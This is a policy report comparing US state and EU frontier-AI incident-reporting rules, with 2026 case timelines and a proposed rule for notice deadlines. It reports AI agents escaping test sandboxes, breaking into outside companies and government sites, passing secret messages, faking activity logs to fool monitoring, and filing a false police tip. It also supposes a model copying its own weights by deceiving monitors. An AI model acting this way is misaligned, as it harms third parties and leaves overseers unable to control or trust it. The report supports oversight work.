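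The Code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the Act. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. The developer needs only reasonable suspicion, not proof, that the model caused a death or an infrastructure failure.

The Code gives developers longer to report a death than a power failure, which makes sense if officials can still limit the damage from a power failure. The Code also covers much smaller harms than the state laws. If a model's advice contributed to one user's death, the developer might have to report it within ten days in Europe. In California, New York and Illinois, a single death must be reported only if it results from interference with the model's weights or loss of control, or forms part of a catastrophe.

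The first European report must also contain more detail, including the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, the developer's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. The developer must also record anything it doesn't know. The analysis of root causes can come later, along with any evidence of connected patterns, such as data on near misses.

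Until the incident is resolved, the developer sends an updated report every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution. Resolution has no fixed deadline, so the four-weekly reports are the main protection against a case that drags on. act legal would have expected the Commission's template to include a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Without one, officials may have trouble putting the reports in a long case in order.

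The Code also requires signatories to report periodically on the model itself. When a signatory releases a model, it gives the AI Office a Model Report on its risks and safeguards. It must update this report if something materially undermines its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. For its most capable models on the market, it must also provide an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. This combination of event-triggered and periodic updates resembles Delaney and colleagues' proposal for internal use, although the Code's six-month duty applies to models on the market. The American summaries cover internal use, so a developer that reports under both systems gives each regulator information that the other may lack.

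Article 73 of the AI Act is a separate rule for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The system's provider must report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, normally within 15 days, but within ten for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code uses the same three limits and adds the five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches. One event can trigger both duties. If software that ranks emergency calls runs on a general-purpose model, and a caller dies after the software wrongly gives the call a low priority, the software's provider may have to report under Article 73 and the model's developer under Article 55.

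### New models and changed frameworks

Releasing a model also triggers a reporting duty under all three state laws. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report covers basic facts, including the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Many developers already publish this information in a system card, a technical document about a new model, and the laws accept a system card in place of a separate report.

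Deploying a model means making it available to third parties for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A developer can therefore use a model internally for months, or give it to outside testers, without publishing anything. Under these rules, Anthropic's early internal use of Mythos Preview would have belonged in a confidential quarterly summary, and the public report would have been due only when outside users received the model.

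The developer also decides when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report. Its framework must explain how it makes that decision, so readers can compare the explanation with what the developer does. But a developer that wants to publish less can set a high threshold for "substantially modified".

Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days after the change. A developer could therefore relax a safeguard on March 1, release a model on March 2 and publish the revised framework on March 31. Its March 2 transparency report would summarise tests made under rules that the public could not read for another four weeks. Under the EU's Code, a signatory must give the AI Office an updated framework within five business days of confirming it, though the public may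 have to wait longer.

The table sets out the four regimes. The European entries for deadlines, follow-up and periodic reports describe the Code.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (Article 55 and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same definition | Same definition | Serious incident |
| Clock | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from awareness of the model's involvement |
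| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to police or another authority | Same | Same | No separate limit |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| First report | Date, reasons it qualifies, short statement, link to internal use | Same | Same | Seven items, including chain of events, evidence and response |
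| Follow-up | Optional amendment | Optional amendment | Optional amendment | Every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Periodic counterpart | Internal-use summary every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Same, 30 days after quarter-end; other schedules need agreement | Same, other schedules need agreement; annual audit from 2028 | Model Report update at least every six months for the most capable models |
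| New model | Public report by release | Same | Same | Model Report to the AI Office |
| Changed framework | Published within 30 days | Same | Same, with the framework duty from 2028 | To the AI Office within five business days |
| Regulator's public report | Annual, from January 2027 | Annual, from January 2028 | Annual, from January 2029 | None specific to these incidents |

### One theft of model weights

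Suppose intruders copy the weights of a large developer's most capable model. On Monday, February 1, 2027, security staff notice an unusual transfer of data out of the company, and on Wednesday they confirm that it contained the weights. The theft has injured no one, and the developer does not know who has the copy. The developer operates in all three states and sells the model in Europe.

In California, the developer owes no incident report. The theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, and this theft has caused neither. The other parts of the definition don't apply because the theft has not caused a catastrophe and the model has not escaped control or deceived anybody. The 24-hour duty doesn't apply either, because it requires a critical safety incident. The next quarterly summary may also omit the theft, because it concerns risks from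 the developer's own use of its models.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident more broadly than its reporting rules do, because it also includes theft of model weights that causes loss of property. The wider definition helps determine which employees are protected, but it does not add to what the company must report. A security engineer who reasonably believed that such a theft created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe could therefore warn the Attorney General and be legally protected from retaliation, even though the employer could lawfully choose not to report it.

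New York and Illinois use the same definition as California's company duty, so the theft does not start their 72-hour reporting deadlines. This is particularly odd in New York, where a bank that suffered a comparable break-in might well have to notify the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, while the AI developer would not have to report to the same department at all. In Illinois, an auditor might learn of the theft when checking whether the developer kept its security promises, but the first audits are not due until 2028 and may not cover the period when it happened.

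In Europe, a developer that has signed the Code must make its first report within five days, which is by Monday, February 8, counting from Wednesday's confirmation. An update is due by March 8, and if the developer closes the case on March 31, its final report is due by May 30. A developer that has not signed must still comply with Article 55, but it could argue that a theft without further damage is not a serious incident. The Act's general definition lists harm to people, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment, and doesn't mention cybersecurity.

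If the developer is a listed American company, securities law may also require it to disclose the theft. The intruders took information from the company's own systems, so Item 1.05 of Form 8-K applies if the theft is material. If executives conclude on Friday, February 5 that it is, the filing is due on Thursday, February 11. Officials in California, New York and Illinois might then first learn of the theft from this notice to investors.

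The state laws would also require a report if the model had copied its own weights to an outside computer by deceiving the company's monitoring system, provided that this showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. If the developer had good reason to believe this at 9 a.m. on February 3, its reports to New York and Illinois would be due by 9 a.m. on February 6, and its report to California by February 18. An uncontrolled copy might pose a similar danger if someone else had stolen the weights, but the states would get a prompt report only if the model had copied them itself.

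A later injury can make the original theft reportable. Suppose the intruders use the copy in a cyberattack that injures a hospital patient on May 3, and investigators give the developer convincing evidence of the link on June 7. The developer must report to New York and Illinois by June 10, 127 days after it confirmed the theft, and to California by June 22, 139 days after. This duty arises only if somebody traces the attack to the stolen weights. The developer can't monitor a copy that runs on someone else's computers, so it may never learn of the injury that would require it to report.

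## What the incidents of 2026 show about the triggers

During 2026, AI agents broke into outside companies and used government websites without permission, mostly while their developers were testing them. Four dates help show how the reporting rules worked in each case: when the event occurred, when the developer detected it, when the developer told the affected party or a government, and when the public found out. An event can go unreported because the law's trigger is too narrow or because nobody has noticed it, and these two failures need different remedies.

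### Five incidents and their dates

In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible, and announced it on July 16. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on July 20. The two companies named OpenAI's models in a joint disclosure the next day, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

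OpenAI agents also breached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the Australian government's benefits agency, on June 18. OpenAI reportedly discovered the breach in August and told the government on September 10. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at a security company, puts the delay between the breach and the notice at 84 days.

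OpenAI's July announcement led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that three Anthropic models had accessed three organisations' systems without authorisation, with the earliest case in April. Anthropic started the search on July 23, had found all three cases by July 24, notified the organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The first two organisations it reached had not noticed the activity.

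Anthropic then widened the search to less serious cases and disclosed several in October, including the 20 visa applications that a model submitted to the State Department, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic told officials on October 8, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026).

Another Anthropic model sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on July 18. A spam filter caught it before any investigator saw it. Anthropic found the submission on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (Hindustan Times). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

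| Incident | Occurred | Developer detected it | Notice to affected party or government | Published | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | July 20 | Hugging Face knew by July 16; OpenAI also told EU authorities | July 16 and 21 | None in California, according to state officials; possibly in the EU |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 18 | August | September 10 | By October | None apparent |
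| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | July 24 | July 27 | July 30 | None apparent |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | By October 8 | October 8 | October 9 | None apparent |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 | None apparent |

The last column covers only the developers. Merken and Scarcella point out that all 50 states require a company to notify people when certain kinds of personal information leak. In the most serious of Anthropic's three cases, the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. If those rows contained personal information, that company might have had to send notices, but it didn't know about the breach until Anthropic told it.

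In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief for the AI governance think tank GovAI, Zaheed Kara observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers and from announcements by developers, victims and government testers. Reports to California are confidential, so the state may have received some. Still, some incidents became public without the developer's help. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, Reuters linked OpenAI in September to agents that had taken over a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed.

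### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below California's threshold

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Applying the law's four categories of critical safety incident to the public facts gives the likely reasons.

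The category for interference with model weights requires a death or bodily injury. The agents stole credentials and entered Hugging Face's systems, but the attack injured no one, and there is no public sign that they took a frontier model's weights.

The category for catastrophic harm requires an event with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The known damage to Hugging Face is far below these thresholds.

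The loss-of-control category also applies only if someone dies or is injured, though it otherwise seems to describe the attack well, since OpenAI had confined the agents and they got out. A company can therefore lose control of hundreds of agents at once, and those agents can attack another business, without the company owing California a report.

The officials' conclusion is easier to dispute for deception, the only category that requires no harm. The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the outside investigation that Mission Local describes. Faking a log is clearly a way of deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring. But the incident counts only if it also happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit deception and showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

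The statute excludes deception only in a test meant to produce it. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and a company that asks a model to break into a practice system hasn't asked it to falsify records. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore reads the exclusion too broadly in taking it to cover the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

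The condition about catastrophic risk gives the officials' view stronger support. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to find the answers to a test, and that nothing they did made 50 deaths more likely. But the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. The law doesn't specify how much the risk must rise or who should measure it. If the attack had qualified, and OpenAI discovered it on July 20, the report would have been due on August 4.

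Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, told Mission Local that SB 1047, his broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. Wiener has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened too.

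GovAI reports that OpenAI notified authorities in the European Union. The EU's Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so if the period began on July 20, the first report would have been due by July 25. The duty may not have applied, because the European rules mainly concern models on the market, and the more capable of the models involved was not yet available. The notice may therefore have been partly a precaution. GovAI objects that even where the European duty applies, it doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with other companies.

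### What a shorter deadline would have changed

The delay before a notice is the time the developer takes to detect the event plus the time it then takes to tell someone. A reporting deadline that runs from detection can shorten only the second. The table shows how many days after the event the notice would have arrived if every incident had been reportable and New York's 72-hour limit had already applied, counted from the date of detection. It gives a range where a date is known only to the month.

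| Incident | Days to detect | Days from detection to notice | Actual total | Total with a 72-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip | 72 | 9 | 81 | 75 |
| Medicare portal | 44–74 | 10–40 | 84 | 47–77 |
| Earliest of Anthropic's three breaches | 85–114 | 3 | 88–117 | 88–117 |

The 72-hour limit would have brought the Philadelphia notice forward by six days, from October 7 to October 1. If Anthropic had found the tip within a week and still taken nine days to tell the police, the police would have heard by August 3. The limit would have made no difference for Anthropic's three breaches, which the company reported in about three days anyway. It could have mattered more for the Medicare portal, where OpenAI gave notice between 10 and 40 days after finding the problem.

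The Hugging Face case is different because the victim noticed the attack on its own, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents about a week after it ended. A broader trigger would have produced a prompt report, at least if the reporting period began when OpenAI made that connection. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. The outside investigators examined only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13 and agreed not to investigate how effectively the company had responded, so they couldn't settle whether OpenAI should have found the problem earlier.

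Members of Congress have asked Anthropic a similar question. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asks whether anyone at the company or at Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environment, saw unexpected network traffic before July 23. The office also asks whether anyone collected the network logs and who was responsible for reading them. The answers could move Anthropic's deadline from July back to April under a rule that starts the reporting period when a diligent company would have known of the incident, but they might not matter under the California law, which starts the period at discovery.

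The difficulty of the search explains little of Anthropic's delay in detecting its incidents. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had reached real organisations; four of those runs reached the same one. It had identified all three incidents by the day after the review began, although the oldest had been in its records for about three months. Anthropic concedes that watching the logs in real time, or reviewing the transcripts more thoroughly, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

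A law could require such searches at fixed intervals. A developer that searched its records every week and took two days each time would find an incident after five and a half days on average and nine at most, by the formula used earlier for quarterly reports. This calendar-based duty would make an event-triggered duty work, like the monthly check for related incidents that EU financial firms carry out.

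The search also has to cover the right records. Anthropic first searched its hacking tests, where internet access was meant to be off. It found the police tip only after extending the search to tests where the model was deliberately given internet access. A weekly search limited to hacking tests would never have found the tip.

Late detection also makes an incident harder to investigate. An organisation that deletes its access logs after 60 days would have no logs left of a breach it heard about on day 84. The TechRadar article therefore recommends that companies keep their audit logs long enough to allow for slow notices. It notes that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May.

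### GovAI's wider trigger and the fear of too many reports

Two of GovAI's seven recommendations would change the trigger most. They would make near misses reportable and include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The other five concern what happens before or after a report. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an agent to its owner, submit to independent investigation of serious cases, and plan and carry out repairs. Governments would test safe harbours for early and candid reports.

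Better tracing would have helped Hugging Face, which knew by July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it but did not learn whose agent it was until several days later. It would also make victims a more useful source of reports, because at present a company that spots an unfamiliar agent in its systems may have nobody to contact.

Extending the law to training and evaluation would have achieved little in California without also adopting the recommendation on near misses, because SB 53 has no general exemption for tests. If the Hugging Face attack had injured somebody, OpenAI would have had to report it even though it began in an evaluation. The change would matter more in Europe, where a developer could argue that the rules don't cover an unreleased model.

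The term "near miss" also needs a careful definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both events that caused real harm and near misses as incidents. By that division, the police tip is a near miss because the spam filter stopped it. The Hugging Face attack did real harm, since somebody broke into the company's systems and the company had to deal with the consequences, but the harm was below SB 53's threshold. A legislature that added near misses to the law without lowering the threshold for actual harm could require reports of attacks that failed but not of moderately damaging attacks that succeeded. It could avoid this by defining a near miss as any event that might foreseeably have led to a catastrophe, whether or not it did some smaller harm.

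The main objection to a wider trigger is that the recipient will get too many reports to read. California's emergency office hints at this when it says that not every cybersecurity incident should be reportable. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* reports that industry and members of Congress have similarly complained that CIRCIA, the pending federal rule on cyber incidents, is too broad.

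For incidents like those already disclosed, the number of reports looks manageable. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between July and October, about half of which involved outside parties. Its author thinks the true number is above 80. He may be inclined to estimate high because his company sells security products, but even 80 reports in four months would be about five a week.

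The number of reports could rise steeply if every near miss in testing required one. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a hacking challenge with internet access and some of the usual safeguards turned off. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents took unauthorised real-world actions in ten of 122 runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but its maintainer rejected it. The institute found no resulting harm.

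Anthropic found that agents misbehaved in six of its 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At the rate seen in the British test, the same number of runs would produce more than 11,500 reports. The British test deliberately made misbehaviour easier, so its rate doesn't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary testing. But the difference between the two figures shows how much the reporting workload depends on the test conditions and on what counts as an event.

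A law can reduce the number of reports by requiring one for each event rather than each run. Anthropic counted this way when it described four runs against the same company as one incident. A regulator could also require reports of events above a threshold and accept voluntary reports of the rest. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines this combination in other industries. Voluntary reports from a few developers wouldn't show how common a problem is, but they could still reveal an unexpected one.

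Eurasia Review proposes that every near-miss report cover the agent's assignment, the limit it crossed, the evidence, how the operator contained it, and the effects. With this common format, a British tester and an American developer could recognise the same failure in each other's reports. Officials could also sort reports quickly, which partly answers the objection about volume.

### The White House asks for immediate disclosure

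President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, to coordinate AI policy and recommend how the government should oversee AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence." Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. On October 9, after Anthropic told the government about the visa applications, the task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a repeat.

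According to PJ Media, the statement added that this process "is not optional". But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays coverage by Anadolu Agency and Axios, found no explanation of how the government would check compliance or what would happen to a company that did not report. A federal agency normally needs authority from Congress to impose a reporting duty, and Merken and Scarcella had found no general duty of this kind a month earlier. The demand is better understood as political pressure, which can work on companies that want government contracts and lenient regulation but does not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

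It also wouldn't have helped with the case that prompted it, because Anthropic had to find the visa applications before it could disclose them. The one from May was at least 130 days old when officials heard about it.

According to Hoefer, the task force used its first formal meeting to assign Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how developers should report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The choice of a defence official suggests that the government sees these events mainly as a security problem. Hoefer warns that a candid report of what engineers knew and which safeguards failed would be as useful to a prosecutor or a plaintiff as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Michael's process will have to address that risk if developers are to report more than the bare fact that an incident occurred.

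### The October guidance and its definitions

On October 16, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. All ten are voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

The guidance introduced the term "control incident" for significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's limits or oversight, even if no one outside the developer is affected. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an agent causes a control incident if it disables its monitor for an hour inside a sealed laboratory, and may cause a near miss if it tries and fails.

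These definitions differ from the usual ones, which are based on harm. The British agent that offered malicious code to a software project caused only a near miss under a harm-based definition, because the maintainer refused the code. Under the federal guidance, it probably caused a full control incident, because it had already gone beyond its task. An official who compares American reports with those from a harm-based system will need to know which definition each report uses.

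The word "uninstructed" matters most in practice. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. If a hacker hides commands in a web page and the agent follows them, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it is not primarily a control incident, though it may still be a cybersecurity incident. The distinction helps investigators decide whether to repair the model or defend it against outsiders, but a developer may not know whether an outsider directed the action when it writes its first notice.

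Anthropic's three breaches show another difficulty, because a developer in its position could argue that the models did what it had asked. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access and asked them to break into a target, but had set no limits on where they could look. The guidance mostly closes this gap because it covers implicit limits as well as explicit ones, and Anthropic clearly didn't intend its models to attack real companies. One of the guidance's examples is also an agent that exploits a weakness caused by human error.

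The police tip is harder to classify. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, so filling in a form was close to what its operator wanted, but sending false information to the police was not. Anthropic would have to decide whether one message that a spam filter caught was "significant", and the word leaves it some discretion.

Under the practices, companies should comply with their existing legal reporting duties, such as any duty to report cyber incidents to CISA. They can also voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with specialised centres at NIST and the NSA. Where appropriate, they should also tell the public as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

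The practices on preparation and detection may do more to shorten delays. Under them, operators define each agent's permitted actions, restrict its network access to an approved list, test the monitors and place hidden markers that reveal when an agent has gone out of bounds. Operators also keep tamper-resistant logs, which would have helped when OpenAI's agents were falsifying their logs. A developer that had done all this would have had a fair chance of noticing its agents on a government website the same day.

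The guidance is less useful to the victims. The TechRadar article points out that the guidance mainly addresses companies that train or evaluate advanced agents, and victims such as Services Australia and the State Department were doing neither when the agents reached them. No practice in the guidance can make a developer warn victims within a set time.

NIST plans to revise its main handbook on incident response, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The revision would include one part on cyberattacks involving AI systems and possibly another on misuse and malfunction. NIST is also considering new advice on logs and on sharing technical evidence. These documents would be guidance too, so they could not impose a duty themselves, but a future law could use their definitions.

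Clayton said on October 17 that the task force wanted a timely and comprehensive reporting process. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the task force is considering mandatory reporting, and Congress has its own bills. In early November, Hoefer described the federal process as still under construction. The task force's recommendations to the president are due on February 1, 2027, 120 days after its creation. The New York and Illinois laws take effect a month before that, with the same definition that left out the Hugging Face attack.

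## Which AI developments call for immediate notice

California, New York and Illinois base a developer's reporting duties mainly on how much harm has occurred. A large group of agents could therefore break into another company without the developer having to report it to California. Lawmakers could instead base these duties on how much an early notice would help, compared with waiting for the next periodic report. That depends on both how serious the event is and what the recipient can do with the information.

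### A rule for choosing the timetable

The following rule is this report's own, and does not come from any law or published proposal. Immediate notice is worth its cost when

p × h × (W − d) > c

- p is the chance that the recipient can act on the notice.
- h is the harm avoided for each day that the notice arrives earlier, if the recipient acts.
- W is the average wait for the next periodic report, in days.
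- d is the deadline for the event-triggered report, in days.
- c is the cost of a notice to the developer and the agency together.

If a scheduled report would disclose an event after W days, a notice due within d days discloses it W − d days earlier. On the Call Report's timetable W is 76 days, so a notice due in three days arrives 73 days earlier.

Suppose a developer confirms that intruders have copied the weights of its strongest model. Immediate notice would cost $40,000 and give officials a 73-day head start. There is a 25 percent chance that officials could do something useful, such as warning likely targets, in which case each day of the head start would avoid $200,000 of damage. The expected benefit is 0.25 × $200,000 × 73 = $3.65 million, about 91 times the cost, so the developer should report at once.

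Now suppose the developer changes its safety framework so that a different committee approves its tests. Officials have a 5 percent chance of acting usefully on this news, each day of earlier notice would avoid $2,000 of harm if they did, and the notice again costs $40,000. The expected benefit is 0.05 × $2,000 × 73 days = $7,300, less than a fifth of the cost, so the change can wait for the quarterly report.

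These figures are invented, and a real official would also have to guess at p and h. Rough guesses are good enough when one side of the comparison is much larger than the other. The theft would justify immediate notice even if officials had only a 1 in 300 chance of acting. The committee change is a closer call, and would justify immediate notice if each day were worth $11,000 instead of $2,000.

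The rule is accurate only if harm builds up evenly, which it rarely does. If the thieves do all their damage within ten days, the notice gains only seven useful days and the benefit falls to $350,000, which is still enough. If they do it within two days, a three-day deadline gains nothing. W is also an average. A quarterly report may come 30 to 121 days after a particular event, so the notice may gain 27 to 118 days. Both W and d should run from the day the developer detects the event, because neither kind of report can shorten the time before detection.

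Some of the omissions are more serious. The figure for h has to include small chances of enormous losses. A 1 in 100,000 chance per day of a $1 billion catastrophe is an expected loss of $10,000 a day, but nobody can measure that probability. The rule also assesses each notice separately, although many weak notices make officials slower to read the important ones. It leaves out how a duty changes the developer's behaviour, including how hard the developer looks for incidents. It also gives no weight to information that nobody can use this month but that an investigator may need in two years. That is a reason to put an event in the periodic report even when it fails the test for immediate notice.

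### Eight developments

Nobody has measured p or h for any of the developments in the table, so the last column applies the rule by judgement.

| Development | What a recipient could do | Why delay matters | Suggested timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Warn likely targets and other developers; start a criminal investigation | Thieves can run the model at once | 24 hours from confirmation, even if nobody has suffered harm |
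| Control incident | Warn outsiders; help to contain the agent | The agent may still be active | 24 hours if it reached outside systems, otherwise 72 |
| Near miss | Warn developers with the same weakness | The next attempt may succeed | 72 hours if only luck prevented serious harm and the weakness remains; otherwise a quarterly list |
| Dangerous-capability threshold crossed in testing | Run its own tests; question the safeguards; warn defenders | Release may be weeks away | 72 hours from when the developer can't rule it out, and always before release |
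| Safeguard found ineffective | Press for a repair; check other developers' models | Users may already be exploiting the flaw | 72 hours if the model is in use and the flaw remains; otherwise quarterly |
| First internal use of a stronger model | Ask about access, monitoring and security | The model may reach sensitive systems from the first day | Short advance notice, with details in the quarterly report |
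| Changed safety framework | Compare versions; ask for reasons | Usually it matters little | Routine report, but notice in advance if the change weakens a safeguard |
| Gradual growth in compute or AI-led research | Revise thresholds; plan staffing | No single day matters much | Quarterly measure, with an event trigger for a jump |

Officials can do little in the first day about a control incident inside a sealed laboratory. But when an agent is inside someone else's network, the victim can shut the agent out as soon as they know about it. In those cases the developer should warn the victim as well as the regulator within 24 hours, which none of the three state laws requires.

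Near misses are harder to sort, as the argument over California's trigger showed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) has a useful test for them. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on June 25, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The bill would cover an event that was reasonably likely to cause a serious risk and failed to do so only for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards. Its examples of such reasons are a third party's conduct, a user's lack of ability or intent, and other good fortune.

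Under this test, a developer might have to report an agent that wrote malicious code capable of serious harm, even if a volunteer noticed and rejected the code. It would not have to report an agent stopped by the developer's own monitor. This would keep the number of reports down, since working safeguards presumably stop most attempts. But it would leave out cases where a safeguard only narrowly worked, so the quarterly report should list those.

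The state laws don't require developers to report a failed safeguard unless it leads to one of the four kinds of critical safety incident. Suppose a researcher finds a phrase that gets past a released model's refusal to help make a pathogen. If the developer blocks the phrase that afternoon and it doesn't work on other companies' models, officials have little left to do. If the developer needs three weeks to fix the problem, officials can press it to restrict access to the model in the meantime.

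First internal use warrants a quick notice largely because the notice costs little to prepare. The developer knows the date in advance and can say in a paragraph which model staff will use and what systems it can reach. If the notice costs $2,000, its benefit exceeds its cost once p × h is above about $27 a day. With such a notice, officials could have learned of Mythos Preview's first internal use in February, whereas a quarterly report might not have reached them until April 30.

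### A threshold crossed between two reports

Reuters reported that on August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra would reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety policy. On September 1, OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) and AFP.

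All of this happened within one quarter, so a report on the Call Report's timetable could have arrived as late as October 30, 84 days after the first statement and 57 days after the release began. OpenAI had told the public by then, but a company that preferred to keep quiet could have given a regulator no warning.

A short deadline would not help much if the trigger came too late. If a 72-hour deadline ran from August 7, the notice would have been due on August 10, 24 days before the release. If it ran from September 1, the notice would have been due on September 4, the day after the release. Under the seven-day limit in the AI Incident Reporting Act, the notice would have been due on August 14 or September 8, depending on the start date.

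The bill's wording could support either date. It covers capabilities that "could" materially help attackers at a scale that seriously threatens security or safety. The seven days run from when the developer knows or reasonably believes that reportable activity has occurred, and OpenAI could have argued that being unable to rule something out is not the same as believing it. Legislators who want notice before release should therefore name the earlier date in the text.

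Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe a voluntary framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets two kinds of threshold. "Yellow lines" are early warnings that call for more protection and oversight, while "red lines" mark unacceptable risk and can lead to limits on development or release. A notice duty could begin at the yellow line, when officials and the developer still have time to prepare. Zhang and colleagues note that the EU's Code asks developers to estimate when their models may pass the highest risk tier. Developers can include that estimate in a routine document and still give officials advance warning.

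### A measure that rose month by month

Anthropic's figures on AI-led research show no obvious day for a notice. In September 2026 the company reported that its model Claude, under human supervision, led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February and 26 percent in August. That is an average gain of about four percentage points a month.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would give a developer seven days to report evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can materially accelerate or automate AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious implications for security or public safety. It is hard to say when Anthropic would have reached that point between February and August, partly because staff usually give a research agent a task, so its work may not count as "unprompted". Once the developer had sent a first report, further growth would fall under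 a vaguer duty to supplement that report with material information.

A quarterly measure with an event trigger for sudden growth suits this kind of change better. For example, a developer might have three days to notify the regulator when the share has risen ten points since the quarter began. At the average pace between February and August, the share would rise that much in about 72 days, and the notice would arrive on day 75, or 46 days before a quarterly report that came on day 121. If a new model raised the share by 20 points in its first month, and the developer measured the share at the end of that month, the notice would arrive around day 33, or 88 days before the report.

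The measure has to be consistent over time. Anthropic noted that it used its own models to rate the work, so replacing the rating model could create an apparent jump or hide a real one. When a developer changes its method, it should recalculate earlier figures. Compute growth also has to be measured carefully, since a developer may buy chips long before using them for training.

On November 18, Governor Newsom published recommendations that include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Officials could not apply a cap sensibly without regular measurements of how much research the models do, so California may soon have more use for these figures.

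### What the proposals would require

Reporting deadlines in the main proposals that set them range from one to seven days. The proposals differ much more in what triggers a report and what officials could do after receiving it.

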